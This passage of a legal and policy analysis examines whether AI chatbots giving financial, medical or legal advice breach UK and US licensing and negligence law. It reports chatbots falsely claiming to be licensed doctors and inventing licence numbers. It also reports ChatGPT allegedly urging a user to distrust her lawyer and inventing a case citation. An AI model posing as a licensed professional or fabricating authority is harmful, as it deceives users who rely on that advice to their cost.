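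EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that only 40% of 5,026 consumers surveyed in April 2026 realised that someone who took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to recourse.

The FCA's distinction therefore depends on what a tool is for, and the perimeter report doesn't say how to classify a general chatbot with a special section for money, such as ChatGPT with its finance service. The FCA's description of tools that "aren't set up" for financial decisions hardly fits a service built to help with them, even though the rest of the chatbot is general. If OpenAI offered the service to British users, its status would probably depend on whether it recommended particular investments or kept to guidance.

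### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. He published his review on 6 July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions. He found the overall framework sound but thought general-purpose chatbots were putting pressure on the line between advice and guidance.

Targeted support lets an authorised firm make suggestions to a group, while a chatbot outside the regulatory perimeter can tailor its recommendation to one person. Mills calls this "advice-like support". Authorised firms told him that they can't offer the same thing without following the full advice rules, so their low-cost services have to be less personal than the chatbot's. He was also concerned about how chatbots might make money, including through referral deals and paid placement. These could create hidden conflicts of interest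 like the one in *Capital Gains*.

Chatbots also carry on a conversation over months. According to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, Mills said recommendations that keep adapting to a user may start to look like regulated advice. This could happen even if no single answer does so on its own. A user might ask about funds in March and mention a redundancy in May, and by June the chatbot could be telling him what to do with the payout.

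Mills recommended that the FCA review the effect of general-purpose models within three to six months, before any extension of the perimeter, according to Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. The review would test how the existing rules on advice and financial promotions apply to conversations. It should cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*. The law firm CMS says in *The Mills Review* that Mills treated this as a foundational step because what customers expect may differ from what the rules provide.

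The FCA would then choose between amending its guidance, recommending that the government change the perimeter, and keeping its current approach. For the longer term, Mills suggested that it seek stronger powers over critical suppliers to the financial system and the power to enforce consumer law directly under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. He also suggested wider use of the Designated Activities Regime, which lets a regulator make rules for an activity without requiring everyone who does it to be authorised. That regime might suit chatbots well, because the FCA could, for example, ban undisclosed commissions on financial recommendations without supervising everything else a chatbot does.

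### The FCA's response in October 2026

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response on 19 October in a speech called *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. She also asked the providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their financial information. EconoTimes noted that the FCA set no deadline. The FCA could only request the disclaimers because it considers these companies outside its remit.

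*FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Rusu accepted that the technology can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". She also criticised some authorised firms for building tools with overstated capabilities, so regulated firms can also present their tools as more expert than they are.

Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Her statement fits Rusu's remark in the speech, also quoted by Professional Adviser, that "our answer is not simply to expand our remit". It also seems to prejudge Mills's review, because one of his three options was to recommend that the government change the perimeter, and the six months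 he suggested don't run out until January 2027. If Woodroffe's position holds, the remaining options are new guidance or the current approach.

The FCA has still tried to influence companies it doesn't regulate. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI products that act on a user's behalf. The document addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

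### The argument that chatbots already break the rules

Some lawyers think the existing rules may already cover chatbots. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, notes that the FCA knows people use these systems to make investment decisions and has warned that the answers can be misleading, yet says that nobody is receiving regulated advice. He thinks this position "deserves serious scrutiny", and he and his colleagues tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice.

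The argument is strong because British law regulates activities. A personal recommendation to buy a particular investment is regulated advice, and Mills says general-purpose models can provide highly personalised recommendations. There is no general exception for a business that mostly does something else. A personal trainer who regularly charged clients for share tips would probably need authorisation, even if most of his income came from exercise classes. The lack of a human adviser doesn't defeat the argument either, because the FCA expects authorised firms to take responsibility for AI services they buy from others.

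Fatchett's article acknowledges "genuine legal complications", and one is whether the provider is giving the advice. The user raises the subject, and OpenAI does not choose which share ChatGPT recommends. But OpenAI does decide whether ChatGPT answers such questions, so it has some control over whether people get recommendations. Another complication is that chatbots give different answers to the same question, and a court would need evidence of what they told people.

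The view in the FCA's perimeter report does not bind the courts. Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence, and a customer can generally recover money paid under the resulting agreement, along with compensation for losses. A subscriber who lost money could therefore sue a chatbot provider, arguing that it needed authorisation, though the loss would have to be large to justify the cost.

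In *AI and retail investment*, UKCFA, a trade body for crowdfunding platforms, argues that under the present line money and risk will move to "the least regulated interfaces, not the safest investments". It cites London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed in 2019. The comparison is imperfect because the FCA had authorised the firm, although the bonds it sold were largely outside regulation. The case does show how badly investors can misjudge which protections they have. UKCFA's members compete for investors' money under FCA rules, so they would gain from stricter treatment of chatbots.

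### The argument for waiting

Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If every chatbot answer about investments required authorisation, many providers would probably make their systems refuse such questions. People who can't afford an adviser would then lose help that the American simulation described earlier suggests may be better than nothing.

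Legislation could also be out of date before it took effect. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and the end of his review. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said in the announcement of the review that relying on broad principles had been critical to keeping pace. Those principles include the Consumer Duty, which requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mills also suggests that, if models become more reliable, the FCA could let authorised firms use AI to give more individual help than targeted support allows.

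These are good reasons not to rush a new law, but weaker reasons to leave the current line vague. The FCA could publish guidance on when a chatbot is "set up" to advise, and this wouldn't require new legislation. The principles Alder defended also apply only to firms inside the perimeter, so they don't help someone who loses money on a general-purpose chatbot's recommendation.

### The European Union

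EU law draws a similar line. Its main investment directive, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about financial instruments. In a May 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, told investment firms that the directive still applies when they use AI. Firms must act in their clients' best interests, and their management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use public tools such as ChatGPT. But it is addressed to investment firms, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot company that deals directly with the public needs authorisation.

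### The example app's position in Britain

If the example app's provider sold it to British users, its share picks would almost certainly be regulated advice. The app recommends particular shares, fits them to each user's savings and advertises them as a service, so it is set up to give advice, which the FCA says ChatGPT is not. The provider would need authorisation and, under the Consumer Duty, would have to show that the subscription was fair value, which would be hard to do for users with small savings. The FCA would not regulate the racing tips. If the app ran on another company's model, the provider would still be responsible for the picks.

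Suppose the provider deletes the share-picking page and the words "expert-level" and relaunches the app as an assistant that answers any question for $30 a month. The model hasn't changed, and a user who describes her savings still gets the same list of shares. On the FCA's current view, the app has probably moved outside the perimeter, and she has lost her right to go to the ombudsman. A British provider can therefore reduce its obligations by saying less about what its product is for.

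## Can a chatbot unlawfully practise medicine or law?

In medicine and law, a provider gains less from keeping quiet about a product's purpose, because American states ban unlicensed practice as well as falsely saying or implying that one holds a licence.

Many statutes ban both practising without a licence and falsely claiming to be a licensed professional, sometimes in the same sentence, so lawsuits about chatbots tend to treat the two bans as one. A retired surgeon who treats her neighbour after giving up her licence breaks the ban on practice, even if she tells him she no longer has one. A man who falsely calls himself a doctor to sell vitamins breaks the ban on false claims, even if he treats nobody. The practice ban resembles the old fortune-telling laws because it covers an activity whatever its quality. The ban on false claims is closer to touting law because it requires a false statement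 of fact, and anyone can check a licence in a public register.

### A legal program in Texas

The best-known American case on software and unlicensed practice is *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999). Parsons sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms, including wills and leases. It asked users questions, suggested suitable documents and filled them in. A Texas committee that polices unlicensed legal work sued, and a federal judge banned sales of the program in the state.

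Parsons compared its program to a book of legal forms, which anyone may publish. The judge thought the program went further because it chose documents for users and adapted them to their answers. He was also concerned that it seemed reliable enough for people to depend on, despite a notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

The Texas legislature reversed the result within months. It changed the definition of practising law to exclude books, forms and software that clearly and conspicuously state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit then lifted the ban on sales without deciding whether the judge had read the old law correctly.

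*Parsons* is therefore a weak precedent, but its reasoning still matters in states without such an exemption. The judge's test was whether the software tailored its output to the user, much like the test in *Lowe* for investment advice, and a chatbot tailors its answers far more than a 1990s questionnaire could. The new law shows that a state can accept some bad legal documents so that people can get cheap ones. It is less clear that the Texas exemption covers a chatbot, which can advise a user on strategy and answer follow-up questions as well as fill in forms.

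### Pennsylvania and "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets people create characters and talk to them. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the service has over 20 million monthly users, who have created more than 18 million characters.

A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and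 practised for seven years.

The investigator then asked if Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania. The character said it was, mentioned having worked in Philadelphia for a time, and gave a licence number, PS306189, that is not valid for practising medicine in the state. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, though many of them may have known the character was fictional.

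Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or "attempt to offer" to practise it, without a licence. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the Act's definition of unauthorised practice includes purporting to practise and holding oneself out as authorised to do so. The state therefore doesn't have to show that Emilie diagnosed anyone. The Act also lets a court issue an order without proof that anybody was injured. The state is seeking such an order, which National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) describes as directed at characters that purport to be health care professionals.

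It is harder to establish who claimed that Emilie was a doctor. The law firm Dechert points out that a user created the character, so the company may not have written the description. But the licence number came up in conversation, and the company's model presumably generated this made-up number. The complaint accuses the company of "allowing" a character to talk to the public while posing as a licensed doctor, which covers both the description and the number.

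The state's case is stronger on the licence number than on the description. Character Technologies could have found the problem by asking its medical characters the question the investigator asked, and a real-looking licence number adds little to a story. The description is harder to judge because fiction is full of doctors, and an actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't practising medicine. The company also tells users in a standard notice that characters aren't real people and that they should treat what characters say as fiction. But the comparison with an actor weakens once a user describes his own symptoms and the character offers to assess them.

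Other companies' chatbots have also posed as doctors. In June 2026 a reporter for Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania news organisation, described symptoms to companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. On some sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description himself. A user who does that is hardly deceived about the character's origin, but could still believe the medical advice.

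The court doesn't appear to have ruled on Emilie before Character Technologies entered bankruptcy. By 14 October 2026 Pennsylvania's attorney general had joined 39 others in asking that any sale of the business include safeguards for children's safety and the privacy of users' conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). American bankruptcy law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but it generally lets governments continue to enforce public-safety rules, so Pennsylvania could probably still seek its order. A buyer would then have good reason to remove the medical characters.

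### An insurer sues OpenAI

The main case about legal work concerns a woman who used ChatGPT against her lawyer's advice. Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose staff had disability insurance from Nippon Life. The insurer stopped her benefits in 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled, giving up all her claims in return for a payment, and the court closed the case for good.

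A year later she wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer explained that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked if he was gaslighting her. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT said he was, and that she then fired her lawyers and continued on her own with ChatGPT's help.

ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the settlement's terms only later. She filed it in January 2025, and three weeks later the judge refused to reopen the case, ruling that "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. By then she had begun a second lawsuit, against other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. By March 2026 she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in that case alone, along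 with 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof.

One of Dela Torre's filings cited *Carr v. Gateway*, but no case with that name and citation exists. When the insurer's side asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT replied that it knew the case and summarised it. Nippon Life says Dela Torre's filings have cost it about $300,000. It is seeking that amount, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

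The complaint accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and engaging in the unlicensed practice of law under the Illinois Attorney Act. On the first two claims, the two sides dispute whether a company can have the necessary knowledge or intent through a chatbot. The Act, which dates from the 1800s, prohibits practising law without a licence and "holding himself or herself out" as providing legal services. Illinois courts define practice broadly, to include preparing court papers and, in general, giving clients legal advice. If a human stranger had drafted Dela Torre's motion, that would fall well within the definition.

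Illinois also has a 1917 statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls it the obvious statute to use against a company accused of giving legal advice through a chatbot, but Nippon Life did not plead it. The omission gives OpenAI a possible defence, because the Attorney Act was originally about unlicensed individuals.

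In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool.

The argument that ChatGPT is not a person is weaker than the argument that it lacks skill, because Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, and the law treats a company as a person for most purposes. Lack of skill is also an odd defence, since licensing exists partly to keep unskilled people from advising the public. Kalish also finds it inconsistent for OpenAI to praise ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while calling it a program that predicts the next word.

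OpenAI's point about self-representation is much stronger. People may conduct their own cases, and nobody thinks a publisher practises law when a litigant copies an argument from its legal textbook. ChatGPT did far more than a textbook, if the complaint is right, but Dela Torre decided what to file and signed it herself. A ruling that OpenAI practised law by drafting her papers could make it risky for any company to offer a chatbot that helps people write their own court papers.

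Nippon Life is also an unusual plaintiff for this kind of claim. Kalish describes *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the limits on legal representation protected the person being represented from unskilled "pretenders". By that reasoning, the Act would most naturally protect Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers and her motion. Nippon Life was her opponent, and its expense came from having to answer her. The judge had not decided Nippon Life's case when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026.

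### Suits by users in California

Users have also sued. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a California state court case in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The dispute is mainly about harm, and he could make the same complaint about a licensed doctor.

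California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs use the licensing rules indirectly, because it allows someone who has lost money or property to sue over a business practice that breaks another statute. The *Raine* complaint, which concerns a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, includes such a claim, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's rules on practising psychology without a licence. If courts accept that argument, private plaintiffs could use a licensing statute that normally only the state would enforce, although this route generally leads to refunds and court orders, not damages.

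### New statutes and bills

Legislators have begun to write rules specifically for AI, which avoids the argument over whether a chatbot is a person. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, takes the narrower approach of targeting false claims. It bars companies from using terms, in an AI product or its advertising, that indicate or imply that a licensed human health professional is providing the advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. Emilie's answers would have been easy to challenge under this law, but a chatbot that discusses depression without pretending to be a doctor complies with it.

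Several states have gone further on therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois, which acted in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but does not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. Nevada bans companies from offering AI that is programmed to provide mental health care that would need a licence if a person provided it, and from claiming that their AI can provide such care.

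Bans on AI therapy are hard to define because a sympathetic conversation about a divorce can resemble therapy. A ban on services sold as therapy is workable, but a ban on every comforting conversation would cover most general-purpose chatbots, and enforcing it would require examining huge numbers of private chats.

New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in 2025, would apply the ban on unlicensed practice to chatbots across many professions, including medicine, psychology and law. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for any substantive response or advice that would be a crime of unlicensed practice if a human gave it. Users could sue for their losses, and the owner could not avoid liability just by telling them they were talking to an AI. The bill would make a case like Dela Torre's simpler in New York, because a court would only have to ask whether a person would have committed that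 crime by writing the motion.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is mainly about protecting children from AI companions. It would also bar any chatbot from representing that it is a licensed professional, such as a therapist, doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. This would extend California's approach to more professions and to the whole country.

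### Should the law reserve this work for people?

The best argument for a practice ban is that it works before anyone is hurt. Patients and clients usually can't tell good advice from bad, so the state tests professionals first and can later take away their licences. No licensing board tests chatbots or can bar them from practice. This matters in Dela Torre's case because, according to the insurer, a chatbot's responses persuaded her to reject a correct answer from a licensed lawyer. A chatbot will also keep drafting hopeless motions for as long as the user asks, whereas a lawyer who wrote dozens of them would risk sanctions.

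The best argument against applying unauthorised-practice laws to chatbots is that many people who ask a chatbot have no professional to ask instead. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Some of those filings are surely worthless, but others come from tenants and debtors who would otherwise have filed nothing and lost by default.

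There is also some evidence that AI therapy can help. In a randomised trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults four weeks of access to Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental health conditions. Its users' symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial is not evidence that an ordinary chatbot would help. But a ban on all AI therapy would also keep a product like Therabot from people who can't find a therapist.

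Professional self-interest is also part of the history. Before the mid-nineteenth century, Kalish writes, many states let almost anyone practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the privilege to every voter. Corporations doing legal work later competed with lawyers, and Illinois passed its law against such corporations in 1917. This history is a reason to ask for evidence that a particular ban protects clients, though it does not make the rules wrong.

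These objections are strong against a broad practice ban such as S7263, which would mostly hurt people who can't pay a professional, but they barely apply to a ban on false licence claims, because a poor patient gains nothing from an invented licence number. Free-speech law may also limit practice bans, although Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's licensing of out-of-state doctors who treat patients by video. A sensible compromise would be to punish false claims everywhere and reserve for licensed professionals only the work where mistakes are worst, such as prescribing drugs.

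### The example app's health and legal answers

The example app is at some risk under both rules, and how much depends on how specific its answers are. If a user asks what shingles is, the answer is general information, like an encyclopaedia entry. But if she uploads a photograph of her rash and the app tells her that she has shingles and which drug to take, it is doing what a doctor does. The provider could then face a claim of unlicensed practice, even if the diagnosis is right.

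In law, too, explaining how eviction works is safe almost anywhere, but drafting a tenant's defence to a particular eviction is close to what Nippon Life calls practising law in Illinois. In Texas, the provider could argue that the app is covered by the software exemption passed after *Parsons*, provided it displays the required statement. That exemption would not cover the health answers.

The slogan "expert-level" probably doesn't break a ban on false licence claims by itself. It means the answers are as good as an expert's, which may be untrue, but AB 489 covers implying that a licensed human is giving the advice. A character named "Dr Grace" with a stethoscope would be a much clearer violation, as would a model that answers yes when a user asks if it is a doctor.

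The provider can easily reduce that last risk by asking its own app the Pennsylvania investigator's questions before launch and after every update. Avoiding unlicensed practice is much harder, because the specific answers that create the risk are also the ones people are most willing to pay $30 a month for.

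## Can someone harmed by wrong AI advice recover damages?

Licensing laws can stop a company from giving advice, but they rarely compensate the people who have already followed it. An injured user usually has to sue for damages. She can argue that the provider gave her careless advice or sold her a defective product.

### When careless words create a duty

English judges long refused to award damages for financial losses caused by a careless statement unless the speaker had lied or had a contract with the victim. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed this in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was booking advertisements for a company called Easipower and would have to pay for them if Easipower didn't. Through its bank, the agency asked whether Easipower could be trusted to pay £100,000 a year. Easipower's bank, Heller, replied free of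 charge that the company was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements". Easipower soon went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000.

In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the judges held that a person with special skill who undertakes to use it for someone else can owe that person a duty of care, even without a contract or payment. The skilled person must know, or have reason to know, that the other person will rely on him. Heller escaped liability only because it had given its answer "without responsibility".

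American judges worried more about how far such a duty might spread. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender that relied on the certification lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

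Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts is a compromise between these positions. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of case law, and many state courts follow it. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably rely on it. But the information must be for guidance in "their business transactions", and the supplier is liable only to the people he means to guide, or to a limited group he knows will receive the information.

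In 1987 a New York City judge applied similar reasoning to an early online service. An investor had paid for access to Dow Jones's computerised news, relied on a misleading report about a Canadian oil company, and lost money. The judge ruled against him because she thought his relationship with Dow Jones was no closer than a newspaper buyer's relationship with the publisher.

The example app has a weaker defense than Dow Jones had. It writes each answer for one subscriber and knows who she is and what she wants to do with it, so its potential liability for each answer is to one person rather than the unlimited class that worried Cardozo. A provider with 50,000 subscribers could still owe a duty to each of them, but it also charges each of them $30 a month.

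The subscriber must also show that relying on the answer was reasonable. Courts consider how much the speaker seemed to know, how easily the listener could have checked, and whether the setting was serious. A provider will point out that most people know AI makes mistakes, as 73% of the young investors in the FCA's survey did. That argument is harder to make for a company that invites people to rely on its answers by advertising them as "expert-level".

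### Judging a seller by the skill it claims

Section 299A of the Restatement requires people who provide services in a profession or trade to use the skill and knowledge that members in good standing normally have, unless they have claimed to have more or less. A surgeon who calls herself a specialist must therefore use the skill and knowledge of a specialist.

The same idea applies to people who had no right to practise. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence. But the chiropractor had to meet the standards of people who lawfully gave such treatment, because he had held himself out as qualified. New York's legislature has since made practising medicine without a licence evidence of negligence in injury cases.

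An AI provider might argue that it sells software and doesn't practise a profession. The chiropractor's case suggests that this shouldn't matter much if the company offers to do a professional's work. On that view, a court should compare an app's answer about a rash with a competent doctor's, and it would be no defence that the app was as good as other chatbots. The comparison would be harder for share picks, because competent advisers often disagree about them.

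### When an opinion can be false

A person suing for negligent misrepresentation must show that the seller was careless and that the information was false or misleading. The second is difficult to show when the seller gave an opinion or a prediction.

Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. In the *Omnicare* ruling, Justice Kagan held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it has a much weaker basis than a reasonable listener would assume. One of her examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. She added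 that speakers don't have to mention every fact that weighs against their opinion.

*Omnicare* concerned a statute on share offerings, so it doesn't directly govern an app's answers, but its reasoning fits them well. Suppose the app tells a user that a share has "an 85% chance of beating the market this year". She would reasonably assume that the 85% came from a calculation. If the language model just wrote a plausible number, the statement is misleading even if the share does well.

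Credit ratings are the closest precedent for selling such predictions. A rating is an agency's opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and after the 2008 financial crisis many investors sued over ratings that had proved far too high. American courts disagreed about these suits. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a suit by Ohio pension funds because it saw the ratings as predictive opinions. Two years later a California appeals court let the state's public pension fund, CalPERS, sue Moody's and Standard & Poor's over $1.3 billion of investments. It reasoned that an opinion can count as a statement of fact when the speaker claims special knowledge that the listener lacks. Both agencies settled, for more than $250 million in total.

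An Australian court went further in a case over complex notes that the bank ABN Amro had designed. Standard & Poor's had given the notes its top rating, and local councils that bought them lost most of their money. The judge held in 2012, and an appeals court agreed in 2014, that the rating implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for it and had taken reasonable care in preparing it. Neither was true, partly because the agency had used the bank's figure for market volatility instead of calculating its own. The agency owed the councils a duty of care even though they had never paid it.

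These cases treat a forecast as a statement about how it was made, much as Lord Denning did with Esso's petrol estimate. A seller can therefore be liable for having no method behind a forecast, but not merely because a forecast made with a sound method turned out to be wrong.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on careless advice from a chatbot concerned an airline refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to the page containing that policy.

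Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

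The rest of the reasoning followed the Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation, which derives from *Hedley Byrne*. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct page did not excuse this, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

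*Moffatt* is useful against any provider that blames its model, but it is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially, in a message to a mailing list of fellow lawyers days after the ruling.

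The facts also made the case unusually easy. The chatbot had misstated Air Canada's own refund policy, which the airline could easily have checked, but nobody can look up whether a share pick is right. Rivers could infer carelessness because the airline did not explain how its chatbot worked. A large AI company would bring evidence of extensive testing and could argue that it had taken reasonable care despite the model's mistake.

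### Mushrooms and maps

Under strict product liability, an injured person can recover without proving that the seller was careless, but she must still show that a product harmed her. American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. The book's paper and print had no defect, and the court refused to extend product liability to its ideas because it feared that strict liability would make authors reluctant to share them. It also rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

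The same court had earlier treated navigation charts for pilots as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner crashed on its way into Las Vegas. The pilots' chart showed the approach in two drawings of the same size, one covering 15 miles and the other three. Every figure on it was correct, but a pilot who glanced from one drawing to the other could easily misjudge the plane's position. In later cases, courts also held the chart maker liable for wrong information, even when it had copied that information accurately from the government.

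The judges in *Winter* compared a chart to a compass, which people use as a tool, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested, in passing, that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product.

An AI answer has features of both a book and a chart. People can disagree with it, as they can with a book. But a user who photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat is using the app as an instrument, with even less judgment than a pilot needs to read a chart. The Las Vegas case seems especially relevant to implied expertise because presentation alone made that chart dangerous, which suggests that a confident layout or tone could be a defect in an app.

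The EU's highest court took a similar view of printed advice in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbalist's tip to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the newspaper's own characteristics. She could still have sued under national negligence law.

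### Treating a chatbot as a product

In the leading American case on whether a chatbot is a product, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following a long attachment to characters on its app. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

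Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claim in May 2025. As quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She was referring to design choices such as the failure to check users' ages. Whether the output is also protected speech is a separate question.

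Lawyers interpret the order differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) links it to earlier rulings on social media addiction and says it rejected the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left the question open. Both are partly right, because Conway decided only that the claim could go ahead, and no trial tested the facts. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026.

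OpenAI now faces the same question in many lawsuits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against it, most of them about suicide, delusions or other psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported.

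Conway's distinction works well for a missing age check. Wrong medical advice is closer to the mushroom guide, because the words themselves cause the harm. Plaintiffs therefore have to describe a wrong answer as the result of a design decision. A Florida pastor's case is one example.

### The pastor and the recliner

Scott Winters, the pastor who says ChatGPT's advice led to his pulmonary embolism, had spent years seeing doctors who largely dismissed his symptoms. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in June 2024, and at first it told him to see a doctor about symptoms such as a numb thigh. As he asked more personal questions, it allegedly did so less often and gave more specific recommendations, including doses of supplements.

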